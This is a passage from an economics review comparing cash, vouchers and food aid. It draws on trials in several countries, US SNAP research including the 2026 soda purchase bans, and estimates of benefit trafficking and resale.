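Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, found the same pattern in Mexico's food assistance programme, which gave poor households either money or a box of ten foods. The box was worth less than households would have spent on food anyway, and it did not distort their total food consumption. It did shift their consumption towards some of the ten foods, by widely varying amounts, but this made little difference to the nutrition of women and children. The box was worth a third more than the cash at local prices, so the comparison, if anything, favoured food.

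American evidence on total food spending is more divided. In the early 1990s the United States replaced food stamps with cheques in several demonstration projects, and Fraker, Martini and Ohls assessed four of them in 1995. Hidrobo and colleagues describe the result as a puzzle for the standard theory, because people with stamps spent a larger share of the benefit on food than people with cash. However, cheques lowered food spending somewhat in San Diego but made no clear difference in one of the Alabama trials. Two later studies, neither of them randomised, reached different conclusions. Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009) compared counties that had introduced food stamps at different dates, and found that a dollar of stamps raised food spending by about as much as a dollar of cash. Hastings and Shapiro used supermarket records and found that stamps raised it by more.

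Harnack and colleagues (2016) tested different rules for a food card. For 12 weeks they gave low-income adults around Minneapolis and St Paul money that they could spend only on food. One group earned a bonus on fruit and vegetables, a second could not buy sugary drinks, sweets or sweet baked goods, a third had both the bonus and the ban, and a fourth had neither. Diets improved most clearly in the group with both, compared with the group with neither. The trial therefore supports pairing a ban with a subsidy more than it supports a ban alone. It had no cash group, so it cannot show whether any of the cards did better than cash.

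### Where most households wanted less food than the voucher covered

In the Ecuadorian towns, the voucher was small relative to the food budget. In *Comparing Cash and Voucher Transfers in a Humanitarian Context*, Aker (2014) studied 474 households for whom it was large. They had fled fighting in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo and lived in one informal camp. They earned about $2.50 a week, mostly as day labourers and porters, and ate between one and two meals a day.

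The charity Concern Worldwide gave every household $130, with $90 paid in September 2011 and $20 in each of two later instalments. Half of the households, chosen by lot, received cash through a local cooperative. The other half received coupons for a fair in the same town, which they had to spend that day. The first fair sold clothes, school places and small animals as well as food, but the other two sold only food. Organisers left out meat, doughnuts and beer. Aker estimates that only about a fifth of households had been spending more on food than the later coupons were worth, so the restriction would constrain most households in the camp.

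Households with cash spent the last instalment on about seven categories of purchases, and those with coupons on three or four. Households with cash were 65 percentage points more likely to pay school fees, 55 points more likely to buy meat and 43 points more likely to repay debts. Fewer than 1% spent the cash on doughnuts or beer. Households with coupons spent $8.36 of a $20 coupon on salt, compared with 78 cents in the cash group. They usually bought a 25 kg box, which they could store or sell.

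These purchases made no measurable difference to the range of foods people ate, the number of meals they had, their incomes or their possessions. Aker thinks this is most likely because coupon holders resold or shared what they had bought. The trial may instead have been too small to detect modest differences. Violence drove about half of the camp into the hills during the study, and the final comparison covers 178 households. The trial also had no group that received nothing, so it can compare cash with coupons but cannot show how much either helped.

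Coupons cost $14.35 per recipient to run, compared with $11.34 for cash. Once the cash accounts were open, further payments would have reduced the cost of cash to about $6. Both groups travelled 20 km to collect their aid, but coupon holders also had to get their goods back to the camp the same day, and one woman who wanted two boxes of salt could carry only one. A trip with transport cost $5, a quarter of the value of a later coupon.

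### Niger, Uganda and Yemen

The Ecuadorian trial was one of four that the International Food Policy Research Institute ran with the World Food Programme between 2010 and 2012. *Enhancing WFP's Capacity and Experience to Design, Implement, Monitor, and Evaluate Vouchers* (Hoddinott, Gilligan and colleagues, 2013) summarises the results of all four. The other three trials compared only cash and food, in rural areas with working grain markets.

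| Country | Payment | Food consumption score with cash, compared with food parcels | Extra cost to deliver food, per payment | What recipients wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | $40 a month for six months | About the same | $8.47 | Cash the most popular, vouchers the least |
| Niger | $55 a month for six months | 10% to 11% lower | $8.91 | 61% all food, 10% all cash |
| Uganda | $10.25 per child every six to eight weeks for a year | 10% higher | $2.91 | Over 90% a mix, with about half in cash |
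| Yemen | $49 every two months, three times | 9% higher | $6.28 | All cash, by the end |

Cash did best in Uganda, where the payments went to families with a child in preschool. Families given cash obtained about 18% more calories than families given food, and spent about half the money on food. Cash reduced moderate and severe anaemia among the older preschool children and improved several measures of five-year-olds' mental development, while food did neither. Parents given cash also reported that the preschools were open on more days.

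In Yemen, people who received food parcels ate about 100 more calories a day than people who received cash, all from the wheat and oil in the parcels. Those who received cash ate a more varied diet with more meat. Officials had feared that they would spend the money on qat, a leaf that many Yemenis chew as a mild stimulant, but the two groups spent the same amount on it.

In Niger, by contrast, households given food parcels had more varied diets than those given cash. The households were very poor and faced a hungry season before each harvest. Many of those with cash bought grain in bulk, because it was the cheapest source of calories and they did not know what it would cost later. They also bought farm supplies and repaired their houses before the rains. Buying grain before its price rises can be sensible even though it lowers a score that rewards variety. But families with food parcels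 also cut children's portions and bought food on credit less often, which is harder to explain by early grain buying. Food parcels seem to have helped more than cash during those months.

### The cost of delivery

In all four countries food cost more to deliver than cash. In Uganda the difference was more than a quarter of one child's payment. Food needs lorries, warehouses and people to repack bulk sacks into rations, and these costs do not fall much as a programme grows. In Ecuador most of the cost of vouchers was staff time spent choosing supermarkets, negotiating contracts and settling accounts. The main cost of cash there was making the debit cards.

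These figures leave out the price of the food. An agency that buys in bulk far below the local market price could close part of the gap. In Ecuador, however, the World Food Programme paid $46.76 for food that would have cost $40 in local markets. In total, a $40 food parcel cost $58.22, compared with $43.27 for a $40 voucher and $42.99 for $40 in cash.

Hidrobo and colleagues also estimated the delivery cost of a 15% improvement in each outcome. For calories, the one measure on which food parcels did best, it was $8.19 with food, $3.74 with cash and $2.73 with vouchers. Food was the most expensive way to improve every outcome they measured, and vouchers were usually the cheapest. The ranking of vouchers and cash depends on judging them by the agency's goal of better diets, and it leaves out the lower debts of households that received cash.

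The time and money recipients spent collecting aid depended less on its form than on where officials put the collection points. In Uganda, recipients of cash and recipients of food both travelled for about half an hour and waited for about 80 minutes. In Yemen, there were fewer places to collect cash nearby, and in one province recipients spent a tenth of their money on getting there.

### What recipients said they preferred

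When researchers ask people which form of aid they would like next time, many choose the one they already have. In Ecuador, 77% of cash recipients wanted all cash, 55% of food recipients wanted all food and 56% of voucher recipients wanted all vouchers. But only 9% of cash recipients wanted to stop receiving cash, while 28% of food recipients wanted to stop receiving food and 31% of voucher recipients wanted to stop receiving vouchers. Voucher recipients complained mainly that supermarkets charged higher prices, although the researchers found price differences for only some goods, such as fruit and meat.

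Hoddinott and colleagues concluded that no form of aid is always preferred and that preferences depend on local conditions. In Niger, even among people who had been receiving cash, half would have preferred only food, perhaps because it protects against price rises. Ugandan recipients wanted some of each, whichever they had been receiving. In Yemen, most people who received food parcels preferred food at first, but by the end all cash was the most popular choice. Some 80% of those who received cash wanted only cash, despite the long journeys. These findings suggest that people want cash where they trust the shops to have food at a steady price.

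### Rice or a debit card in Indonesia

The largest of these experiments had no cash group. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Food Vouchers*, studied Indonesia's replacement of free rice with a debit card that bought only rice and eggs. The government could not afford to switch all 105 districts that were ready, so it chose 42 at random to switch in 2018 and planned to switch the others in 2019. Together the districts had 53 million inhabitants.

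Under the old programme, each listed household was entitled to 10 kg of rice a month, worth about $7. Village officials handed it out and usually divided it among many more families than were listed. The card carried 110,000 rupiah, about $8, and went straight to a woman in each listed household, so officials could not split the benefit.

The total amount of aid was about the same with cards as with rice, but it went to different people. Households that received anything got an average of 112,000 rupiah a month with cards and 67,000 with rice. Poorer households as a group received 46% more with cards, and the poverty rate among the poorest 15% fell by a fifth. But poorer households were also 16% less likely to receive anything, because villages could no longer give rice to needy neighbours whom the list had missed. Better-off households were 49% less likely to receive anything. Whether a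 country gains from such a switch depends on how accurate its list is and whom village officials had been helping.

Cards also cost less to administer, at 0.75% to 2% of the benefits against 4% for rice, but they did not reduce the amount that went missing between the treasury and households. The new village banking agents processed the benefits, but Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2025) detected no wider effects in a later paper, *Financial Spillover Effects from Electronic Government Transfers*.

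These gains support paying aid directly to named people, but they are not evidence for restricting what the aid can buy. A card that held ordinary money would also have bypassed the village officials, and the Indonesian experiment cannot show whether limiting the card to rice and eggs added any benefit.

Only a small part of the experiment bears on restriction, but its result is hard to reconcile with Southworth's theory. Nearly every eligible household ate more than 10 kg of rice a month before the switch, so the rice benefit had not forced them to eat more rice. Adding eggs to the list should have changed nothing beyond the effect of the larger benefit. Yet eligible households ate 4.3% more egg protein in total, and the poorest 5% ate 11.7% more. Their consumption of other foods did not rise systematically, which suggests that the list itself made the difference. The result for all eligible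 households is only weakly significant. If it is right, a government can nudge diets through its choice of listed foods even when the restriction does not bind, much as Thaler's mental accounting would predict.

### Prices

A trial in a few neighbourhoods cannot show what happens to prices when everyone is paid at once. The Ecuadorian programme reached about 2% of the population in its two districts, too few to affect shop prices. The Mexican and Indonesian programmes were big enough to do so. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, covers 208 villages between 2003 and 2005. Both cash and food boxes raised demand for food, but only the boxes brought more food into the village, which led to lower prices. Village representatives in Niger also said that food deliveries had pushed down the price of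 millet and sorghum.

In Indonesia, the switch from rice to cards did not change rice prices on average, but prices rose by 3.5% in the quarter of villages farthest from a district capital. The increase added about 6,500 rupiah a month to a typical household's rice costs there, less than half of the 13,500 rupiah that eligible households gained in benefits. Households there without a card paid the higher price with no added benefits to offset it.

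### Small sums for a short time

The Ecuadorian payments were a tenth of a household's consumption and stopped after six months. The longest of the four IFPRI trials lasted a year. Indonesia's card was meant to last, but it was worth only about 7% of the poverty line for a family of four, and the researchers measured its effects four to ten months after the switch. Trials of such payments show how people use a little extra money while their work, rent and debts stay much the same. A family that knows the money will stop within months has little reason to move house, leave a bad job or start a long training course because of it.

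None of the trials replaced a household's main income for years, and none could observe how shops, landlords and employers would respond to such a change. Residents of the Congolese camp came closest to depending on aid, since they had little other income and most received more in food coupons than they would have spent on food. But the food-only coupons came only twice, and each was valid for one day.

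## What food stamp recipients buy

The American food stamp program, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), has run since 1964, much longer than any of the trials. Researchers can study what its recipients buy from millions of shop receipts. In the 2024 fiscal year it gave more than 40 million people an average of $187 a month each, at a cost of about $100 billion. Households with low incomes and few assets qualify. Until 2026, recipients could use their payment cards to buy the same range of groceries in every state, including soda and candy.

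SNAP seldom covers the whole grocery bill. *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures of $353 a month for the average household's benefit and $505 for the average recipient household's grocery spending. Older estimates suggest that 84% to 94% of recipient households are inframarginal, meaning they spend more on food than they receive in benefits. By Southworth's reasoning, SNAP should raise these households' food spending no more than an equal rise in cash income would.

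### Half a million customers of one chain

Hastings and Shapiro tested that prediction with the records of nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain, from February 2006 to December 2012. The records include each customer's payment method, so the researchers could work out when each household started and stopped using a SNAP card. People often join SNAP after losing work or having a baby, and either event would change their grocery bills anyway, so Hastings and Shapiro estimated the effect of SNAP in three ways.

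When households joined the food stamp program, their spending on food that the card covers jumped by about $110 a month, a little over half of the benefit. State records from Rhode Island show that earnings and family size change fairly smoothly around that time, so the benefit is the likelier cause of the jump.

They also studied households that left SNAP. Recipients must prove from time to time that they still qualify, so a household's stay on SNAP often lasts a multiple of six months. Job losses and new jobs do not follow that calendar. If food spending drops more at six or twelve months than in the months between, the lost benefit is probably the cause.

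Changes in the law sharply raised benefits in 2008 and again in 2009, regardless of recipients' circumstances, and the researchers also measured how food spending responded. All three methods produced estimates of 50 to 60 cents in extra food spending per dollar of benefits.

To compare SNAP benefits with cash, Hastings and Shapiro used the price of gasoline, which swung widely in those years. When it rose, SNAP households spent much more on fuel and had less money for everything else, yet they barely cut their food spending. This implies that a dollar of cash changes food spending by at most 10 cents.

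Even households that already spent more on food than their benefits covered spent a larger share of extra benefits than of extra cash on food. In interviews at a Rhode Island food pantry, people often gave different answers when asked how they would spend extra benefits and how they would spend extra cash. After going on SNAP, households also used coupons and bought store brands less often, but only for items that the card covered, as mental accounting predicts.

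Hastings and Shapiro then built a model in which a household has a normal level of food spending and dislikes departing from it. Each dollar of benefit raises that level by a dollar. The model matches the records if the household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid departing from the normal level by $100. For a household that consumes $2,000 a month, that is about $17, so a fairly mild discomfort is enough to produce a large effect on groceries. Impatience alone could not produce this effect, because the benefits are too small relative to what households want to spend on food to constrain them, even at the start of the month.

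The main weakness is that the data come from one chain. A family that joined SNAP and switched to that chain from a competitor would seem to be buying more food. National surveys show only a weak link between joining SNAP and switching stores. The benefit increases of 2008 and 2009 also largely avoid the problem, because they went to people who were already on the program.

### Why earlier work found that stamps were like cash

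Hoynes and Schanzenbach's study of how counties introduced food stamps in the 1960s and 1970s is the best-known evidence on the other side. Their central estimates were 16 to 32 cents of extra food spending per dollar of stamps, compared with 9 or 10 cents per dollar of cash, but their margins of error were so wide that they could not rule out equal effects. With the widest of those margins, an estimate of 32 cents would range from 5 to 59 cents, which includes both the cash figure and Hastings and Shapiro's result.

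Hastings and Shapiro also report later estimates by other researchers. Beatty and Tuttle (2015) used household surveys to study benefit increases between 2007 and 2010, and Bruich (2014) used shop records to study a benefit cut in 2013.

| Study | Change studied | Extra food per benefit dollar | Margin of error | Extra food per cash dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoynes and Schanzenbach | Counties introducing stamps, 1960s and 1970s | 16 to 32 cents | 17 to 27 cents | 9 to 10 cents |
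| Beatty and Tuttle | Increases, 2007 to 2010 | 53 to 64 cents | Not reported | 15 cents |
| Bruich | Cut in 2013 | 30 cents | 15 cents | Not reported |
| Hastings and Shapiro | Joining, leaving and increases, 2006 to 2012 | 50 to 60 cents | As low as 1.5 cents | 10 cents at most |

A randomised evaluation of a summer food benefit for children (Collins and colleagues, 2016) found that each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 58 cents. The estimates vary, and Bruich's is about half of Hastings and Shapiro's, but every central estimate is above the usual figure for cash. Much of the disagreement over whether stamps work like cash therefore comes from differences in the studies' precision. Hoynes and Schanzenbach had too little data to detect a moderate difference, and the cheque-for-stamps trials of the 1990s, which had mixed results, also had much less data than a supermarket chain's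 records provide.

### The first bans on buying soda

Politicians have argued about whether food stamps should cover soda since the program began. The House of Representatives' version of the 1964 law would have excluded sugary drinks, but the final law allowed them. Minnesota asked in 2003 to exclude junk food, New York City asked in 2010 to exclude sugary drinks, and Maine asked in 2015 and again in 2017 to exclude drinks and candy. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, refused each time, under presidents of both parties, citing stigma, complexity and doubtful benefits.

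In April 2025 the Trump administration reversed this policy and invited states to apply. Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia started the first bans on 1 January 2026. Idaho, Oklahoma and Louisiana followed in February, and Texas and Florida in April. All ten states banned buying ordinary soda with SNAP, and many also banned energy drinks, fruit drinks or candy. Recipients may still buy these with their own money.

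By July the department had approved bans in 23 states. But on 22 June a federal judge in Washington, D.C., cancelled the approvals for Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia, after recipients in those states sued. According to Law360's *USDA Lacked Authority To Ban SNAP For Soda, Judge Says*, the judge found that the law the department relied on did not give it the power to approve the bans. Allcott and colleagues describe the grounds as procedural and note that the five states may apply again. Bans were already in force in three of the five, and the department told shops there to stop enforcing them on 2 July.

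In late August eight states had SNAP junk-food bans in force and ten were preparing them, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2026). Ohio planned to start in October. Montana, North Dakota, South Carolina and Virginia were due to start on 1 November, according to Richardson (2026), *SNAP junk-food purchase bans begin Nov. 1*. Start dates have slipped before. *SNAP junk-food bans begin Aug. 31 in South Carolina* (Richardson, 2026) gave dates two months earlier for two of these states. If all five kept to the latest dates, 13 states now have bans. Wyoming, Missouri, Kansas, Hawaii and Nevada plan to follow in 2027 and 2028.

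### Why a ban should change nothing

The bans gave economists an unusually clean test of fungibility, because most recipients can still afford the same groceries when SNAP benefits no longer cover soda. Suppose a household receives $353 a month in benefits and spends $505 on groceries, including $30 on soda. Before the ban, benefits cover $353 and the household pays the other $152. After the ban, it buys the soda with its own money and uses its benefits for more of the other groceries. Those cost $475, so it pays $122 towards them and $30 for the soda, which is still $152.

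The ban would force a change only on households that spend less on permitted groceries than they receive in benefits. Schanzenbach, who had studied the early food stamp program with Hoynes, predicted in 2017 that people would change how they paid for soda but would probably buy as much as before. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues polled 336 researchers in economics and public health. Of these, 29% expected no effect, and about half expected a fall of 5% or less.

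### What happened to soda purchases

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, found that soda purchases fell by about an eighth in the ten states with bans. They used data from July 2025 to June 2026 from a panel run by the market research firm NielsenIQ, whose members scan their receipts into a rewards app. They followed 5,073 households that had reported receiving SNAP in the second half of 2025, including 1,151 in the states with bans, and compared the change in purchases there with the change everywhere else.

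In the states with bans, the average household's soda purchases fell from 185 ounces a month in 2025 to 158 in the first half of 2026. Elsewhere they fell from 180 to 169. These averages understate the effect, because they include the months before the later bans began. When Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas allowed for the starting dates, they estimated that the bans cut soda purchases by 24 ounces a month, or 13%. Purchases of bottled water, which no state restricts, did not change, and neither did households' total spending on food and drink.

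The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Falling enrolment.** The number of people on SNAP dropped from 42 million in July 2025 to 37 million in April 2026, partly because Congress had tightened the work requirements. Families who lost their benefits might have bought less soda for that reason. But among households that reported SNAP in both years, the estimated fall was larger, at 47 ounces.
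- **Fewer shops.** The number of shops that accept SNAP fell by about 8% in the states with bans. It fell by a similar proportion in states without them.
- **Higher prices.** Shops might have passed on the cost of enforcing the bans. The price that households paid for soda went down slightly.
- **Health warnings.** Publicity about sugar would probably have reduced purchases between the approval of a ban and its start. Purchases did not fall until the bans began.

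Some recipients may have crossed state lines to buy soda with their cards, and some shops may have ignored the rules. Either would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas attribute the fall to mental accounting combined with labeling, meaning that a ban changes what recipients consider a proper use of the benefit. A family that thinks of its SNAP card as grocery money must now pay for soda with other money, perhaps what it had set aside for rent or gasoline.

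Allcott and colleagues reached almost the same figure with different data. They followed 15,261 SNAP households from January 2025 to June 2026 in a panel from the firm Numerator, which records whether a shopper paid with a SNAP card. They published their method before seeing any purchases made after the bans, which left them little room to choose a method that suited the result. Purchases of the banned drinks fell by 12.4% (standard error one percentage point), or about 34 cans per person per year.

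Before the bans, about a third of the restricted drinks were bought on receipts that included a SNAP payment. Total purchases would have fallen by about a third if recipients had stopped buying those drinks, and not at all if they had paid for them all with their own money. The actual fall was in between, with purchases down 44% on receipts with a SNAP payment and up 3% on other receipts. Many households evidently paid for their soda separately, as standard theory predicts, but enough did not that total purchases clearly fell.

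The studies agree much more closely on percentages than on quantities. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas report soda purchases of 174 ounces a month per household, while Allcott and colleagues' figures imply more than 600 ounces for a household of three. Both had to estimate the sizes of many bottles and packs, so the ounces are much less certain than the finding of a 12% to 13% fall.

### Which households cut back

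To test standard theory, we need to know whether inframarginal households cut back too. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas could not see each household's benefits, so they divided its spending on permitted groceries by the average benefit for a household of its size, and ranked the households by the result. The top quarter, the most likely to be inframarginal, cut their soda purchases by 40 ounces a month, or 18.5%. The bottom quarter cut theirs by 12.5 ounces, which could be due to chance. The households were not ranked by income, although Nestle (2026), in *SNAP waivers are associated with short-term decreases in soda purchases*, describes the 18.5% as the fall among the poorest households.

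Allcott and colleagues found instead that households that had paid for an above-average share of their groceries with SNAP cut their purchases of the banned drinks by 17%, while the rest cut theirs by 7%. Mental accounting can explain the difference, because a family that thinks of more of its food budget as SNAP money has more spending to rearrange. Standard theory can also explain part of it, since benefits are more likely to restrict a household's choices when they cover most of its groceries. But it does not easily explain the 7% fall among households that pay for most of their food themselves.

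The two results are hard to reconcile, since one shows the biggest cuts among households that spend a lot relative to a typical benefit and the other among households that rely most on the card. Allcott and colleagues have the stronger evidence because their sample was three times as large, they could see when people paid with SNAP, and they chose the groups in advance. The top quarter in the smaller study would include only about 290 households in the states with bans if it was spread evenly between states. But both studies found cuts among households that the bans should not have affected.

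### Purchases, diets and health

A drop in soda purchases is less useful if people get the sugar from something else. In states that still allowed fruit drinks, SNAP households bought 6% more of them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that when a state bans only soda, other sweet drinks replace about 39% of the calories that households cut. They found no clear switch to candy or fast-food soda. Their estimates were too imprecise to show whether total grocery calories changed.

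Neither study measured what people ate and drank, or their health. Allcott and colleagues used other researchers' estimates to predict the effects of a nationwide ban on buying sugary drinks with SNAP. In their model, the average adult recipient loses about a quarter of a pound and is 2.5% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes over ten years, which would prevent about 33,000 cases. They valued the gains at about $1.1 billion a year, about 70% of it from lower health care costs. In a later version, they weighed these gains against the stigma that recipients reported, and concluded that bans probably harm recipients but benefit society as a whole. These predictions are much less certain than the 12% fall, because they rest on many assumptions about how sugar affects health over a decade.

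The evidence on purchases is also recent. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas could compare all ten states only up to two months after each ban began. Allcott and colleagues followed the January states for six months and found that the effect appeared at once and stayed about the same size. If the bans work by changing what shoppers think the card is for, the effect might last as long as the rule does, but shoppers could also get used to paying for soda separately.

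Ver Ploeg, Guthrie and Heflin (2026), in an opinion piece for the *Milbank Quarterly*, doubt that anyone can properly evaluate the bans. They expected the effects to be too small to detect with the available methods. Two teams did find a fall in soda purchases in separate panels, but other objections still apply. Purchase panels recruit people willing to scan receipts for rewards, who may not shop like other recipients. Panels also miss many small shopping trips and meals bought away from home. SNAP enrolment is falling fast, and has fallen by half in Arizona, so the people on the program after a ban differ from those on it before. Both studies followed the same households, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

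Another objection concerns what the states banned. Indiana bans canned coffee without milk but allows it with milk. Some states' candy rules ban chocolate bars made without flour but allow KitKats, which contain flour. Each state introduced its whole list at once, so researchers cannot easily tell which restrictions worked. Ver Ploeg and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether success means keeping public money from paying for soda or improving what recipients eat. The approvals last two years, after which the Department of Agriculture will decide whether to extend them. None of the 23 states has proposed a randomised trial.

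## Resale and black markets

Southworth assumes that recipients cannot turn their vouchers into cash. Some do, usually illegally, and they nearly always lose part of the value.

### Selling the claim or selling the goods

People can turn a restricted currency into cash by selling the claim itself or by buying permitted goods and reselling them. In the first case, a shopkeeper charges a customer's SNAP card $100 without supplying any groceries, gives the customer $50 and collects $100 from the government. These sums come from *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. US regulations treat both methods as trafficking. They also forbid people to buy bottled drinks with SNAP, pour them away and return the bottles for the deposit.

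Most recipients have no reason to do either. Take again the household that earns $1,000 a month and likes to spend 30% of its budget on food, and suppose it can sell vouchers for 65 cents on the dollar. With $300 in vouchers, it spends more than that on food anyway, so it would lose money by selling. With $600, it has more food than it would choose, but the last dollar of food is still worth about 71 cents to it, so it sells nothing. With $900, the last dollar of food is worth only about 48 cents to it, so it sells about $168 of vouchers for $110 in cash.

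That sale makes the $900 of vouchers worth about $804 in cash to the household, compared with $785 if it could not sell. The household recovers only $19 of the $115 it loses to the restriction, while the buyer makes about $59.

At a price of 65 cents, most sellers value their last dollar of food at less than 65 cents, though a family with an urgent bill may also sell food money that it will miss later in the month. Households that value it at 71 cents would still prefer cash, but they don't sell at that price, so counts of illegal sales miss many of the people a restriction constrains. The price also depends on buyers, who will pay less if they are few or fear punishment.

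### What food stamps were worth to recipients

Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*, used data from experiments in two states that had given some recipients cash instead of stamps. She estimated that 20% to 30% of recipients would spend less on food than their benefit if they received it in cash. On average, these recipients valued their stamps at 80% of face value, but a survey in the same paper found that stamps sold for only about 65% on the underground market.

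The two percentages are compatible because households sell the stamps they value least. The 80% is an average over all of a household's stamps, most of which buy food it wanted anyway.

Whitmore put the total loss at half a billion dollars a year. The program paid out $16 billion in 1999, according to GAO's *Food Assistance* (2000), so recipients lost roughly 3% of the value of their benefits. When constrained recipients received cash, some spent less on food, especially on soda and juice, and their nutrition did not suffer. The other recipients spent the same on food either way, as Southworth would have predicted.

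### How much SNAP money shops exchange for cash

The US Department of Agriculture has commissioned estimates of trafficking since 1993. The latest as of December 2025, *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson 2021), covers 2015 to 2017. It estimates that shops exchanged about $1.0 billion of benefits a year for cash, or 1.6% of the total. An older and looser definition, which counts shops that the department barred for any reason, gives $1.27 billion, or 2.0%.

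Nobody observes these sales directly, so Wilson started from shops that officials had already investigated. Undercover investigators had offered to sell benefits to some of them, and a computer system had found suspicious patterns in the card transactions of others. He calculated what share of these shops had trafficked. He then grouped shops by size, ownership, SNAP sales and neighbourhood, and gave more weight to the types that investigators seldom visit. He assumed that 90% of SNAP sales at a small trafficking shop were illegal, and 40% at a large one.

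No evidence supports those last two percentages. Wilson calls them "unrealistically high" and says he kept them to avoid an underestimate. Small shops account for 99% of the total under the newer definition, so if half of the SNAP sales at small trafficking shops were illegal instead of 90%, the estimate would fall from $1.0 billion to about $570 million.

Investigators also choose shops that already look suspicious, and the weights correct for this only in part. But they rarely catch shopkeepers who deal only with people they know. The estimate also leaves out recipients who sell their cards or groceries to other individuals. The government has no standard estimate of trafficking by recipients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018). For the previous period, 2012 to 2014, when the official figure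 was also about $1 billion, GAO thought the true amount could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion.

Trafficking declined while the program was replacing paper coupons with cards. Estimated trafficking by shops fell from $811 million in 1993, the first year estimated, to $241 million a year in 2002 to 2005. About 70% of benefits were on cards by July 2000, according to GAO. A card payment leaves a record of the shop, the time and the amount, while a paper coupon can pass through several hands before anybody takes it to a bank. Wilson says cards may explain the fall, but the earliest estimates also used less complete data. Trafficking has risen since 2005, even as a share of benefits.

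| Period | Share of benefits trafficked | Share of shops that trafficked | Convenience stores as a share of all SNAP shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 1.0% | 8.2% | 38% |
| 2009–2011 | 1.3% | 10.5% | 41% |
| 2012–2014 | 1.5% | 11.8% | 44% |
| 2015–2017 | 2.0% | 14.3% | 49% |

These figures use the older definition, the only one available for every period. In the latest period, about a fifth of convenience stores and about a quarter of small grocers trafficked. The growing number of convenience stores may therefore account for part of the rise, but four data points are too few to prove it. Under the newer definition, Wilson found no trafficking at supermarkets or at shops owned by publicly traded companies. The owner of a corner shop can keep the profit from trafficking, whereas a supermarket cashier would have to steal it from an employer who counts the till.

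Trafficking does not add to public spending, because the government would have paid out the same benefits anyway. The recipients who sell their benefits bear the loss. If shops paid them between 50 and 65 cents on the dollar, shops kept roughly $360 million to $510 million a year of the $1.0 billion in trafficked benefits. The owner of Big Daddy's Meat Market in Atlanta pleaded guilty to a $10 million scheme that paid customers 50 cents on the dollar between 2015 and 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Expert estimates $25B of fraud annually in federal food stamp program*.

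### Resale where people depend on aid

Refugees and displaced people have more reason to sell, because aid makes up much more of their income. In the Congolese camp where half of the households received coupons for a one-day fair, people told Aker that they could sell a $20 coupon for $11.25 to $14.15, or about 55% to 70% of its face value. She could not find out how often this happened. Sellers had to find a buyer and a discreet spot on the day of the fair, while the organisers watched. Traders who bought coupons risked exclusion from future fairs, which were profitable for them.

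Reselling salt was an easier way around the restriction. Households told Aker that they bought the 25 kg boxes specifically to resell, and some seem to have bought less of other foods to afford a whole box. So the restriction led households to spend a large part of their food aid on salt to resell.

In *The Freedom to Choose*, Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021) studied resale in Kalobeyei, a refugee settlement in Kenya. The World Food Programme gave each refugee $14 a month by mobile phone, to be spent only on food. A large proportion of households resold or bartered some of that food, at median prices 18% to 38% below those in the shops. The buyers were Kenyans living nearby and the minority of refugees who had an income, so aid meant for the poorest people gave a discount to people who were better off. In the researchers' model, the resale price depends on how many households earn wages.

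In June 2019 the agency lifted the food restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement, while about 7,000 households elsewhere kept it. Siu and colleagues argue that the choice of area was as good as random. Households with unrestricted money resold less food, ate about as well and reported greater well-being. The restriction still reduced spending on alcohol, tobacco and restaurants, so resale had not completely cancelled its effect.

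Debt kept some families from benefiting when the restriction ended. About 89% of households owed money, and many bought food on credit from shopkeepers who held their SIM or bank cards as security. A family whose grocer holds its card cannot easily get its cash, even if the official rules allow it. Ending the restriction helped households much more if they did not depend on one shopkeeper.

Losses were smaller in the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh, where the World Food Programme gradually replaced food parcels with electronic vouchers. Refugees there are not allowed to work outside the camps. In conference slides, Endara (2026) reports that households with vouchers resold more rice than households with parcels, at about 10% below the price in the agency's shops. They ate as much as the parcel households and consumed about 50% more of other things.

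| Place | What people sold | Loss on the sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, around 2002 | Food stamps | About 35% |
| One shop in Atlanta, 2015–2020 | SNAP card balances | 50% |
| Congolese camp, 2011–2012 | Food coupons | 30% to 45% |
| Kenyan settlement | Food | 18% to 38% |
| Rohingya camps | Rice | About 10% |

The restriction must have constrained the Rohingya more than most Americans, yet the Rohingya lost much less when they sold. The size of the discount is therefore a poor way to compare how tight restrictions are in different places. Rice is easy to sell because all the neighbours eat it, while a SNAP balance is useful only to someone who has access to an authorised shop and is willing to break the law. In most of these cases, sellers lost a larger share of the value on claims such as SNAP balances than on goods, though the places differ in many other ways. The percentages also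 leave out the work of carrying goods home and finding customers.

Some buyers take no cut. In Germany, supporters of asylum seekers pay full value in cash for supermarket vouchers that the asylum seekers have bought with restricted cards.

### Ration coupons in wartime

Wartime rationing creates a different kind of black market from food stamps. From 1942, Americans needed coupons as well as money to buy gasoline and sugar, and the government held prices down. A food stamp pays for goods, so it sells for less than its face value, whereas a ration coupon only gives permission to buy at the official price and gets its value from the shortage.

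Suppose the official price of gasoline is 20 cents a gallon, and drivers who have run out of coupons would pay 50 cents. A coupon for one gallon is then worth up to 30 cents, even though the government gave it away. A car owner who doesn't drive can make money by selling coupons, and nobody has to sell at a loss.

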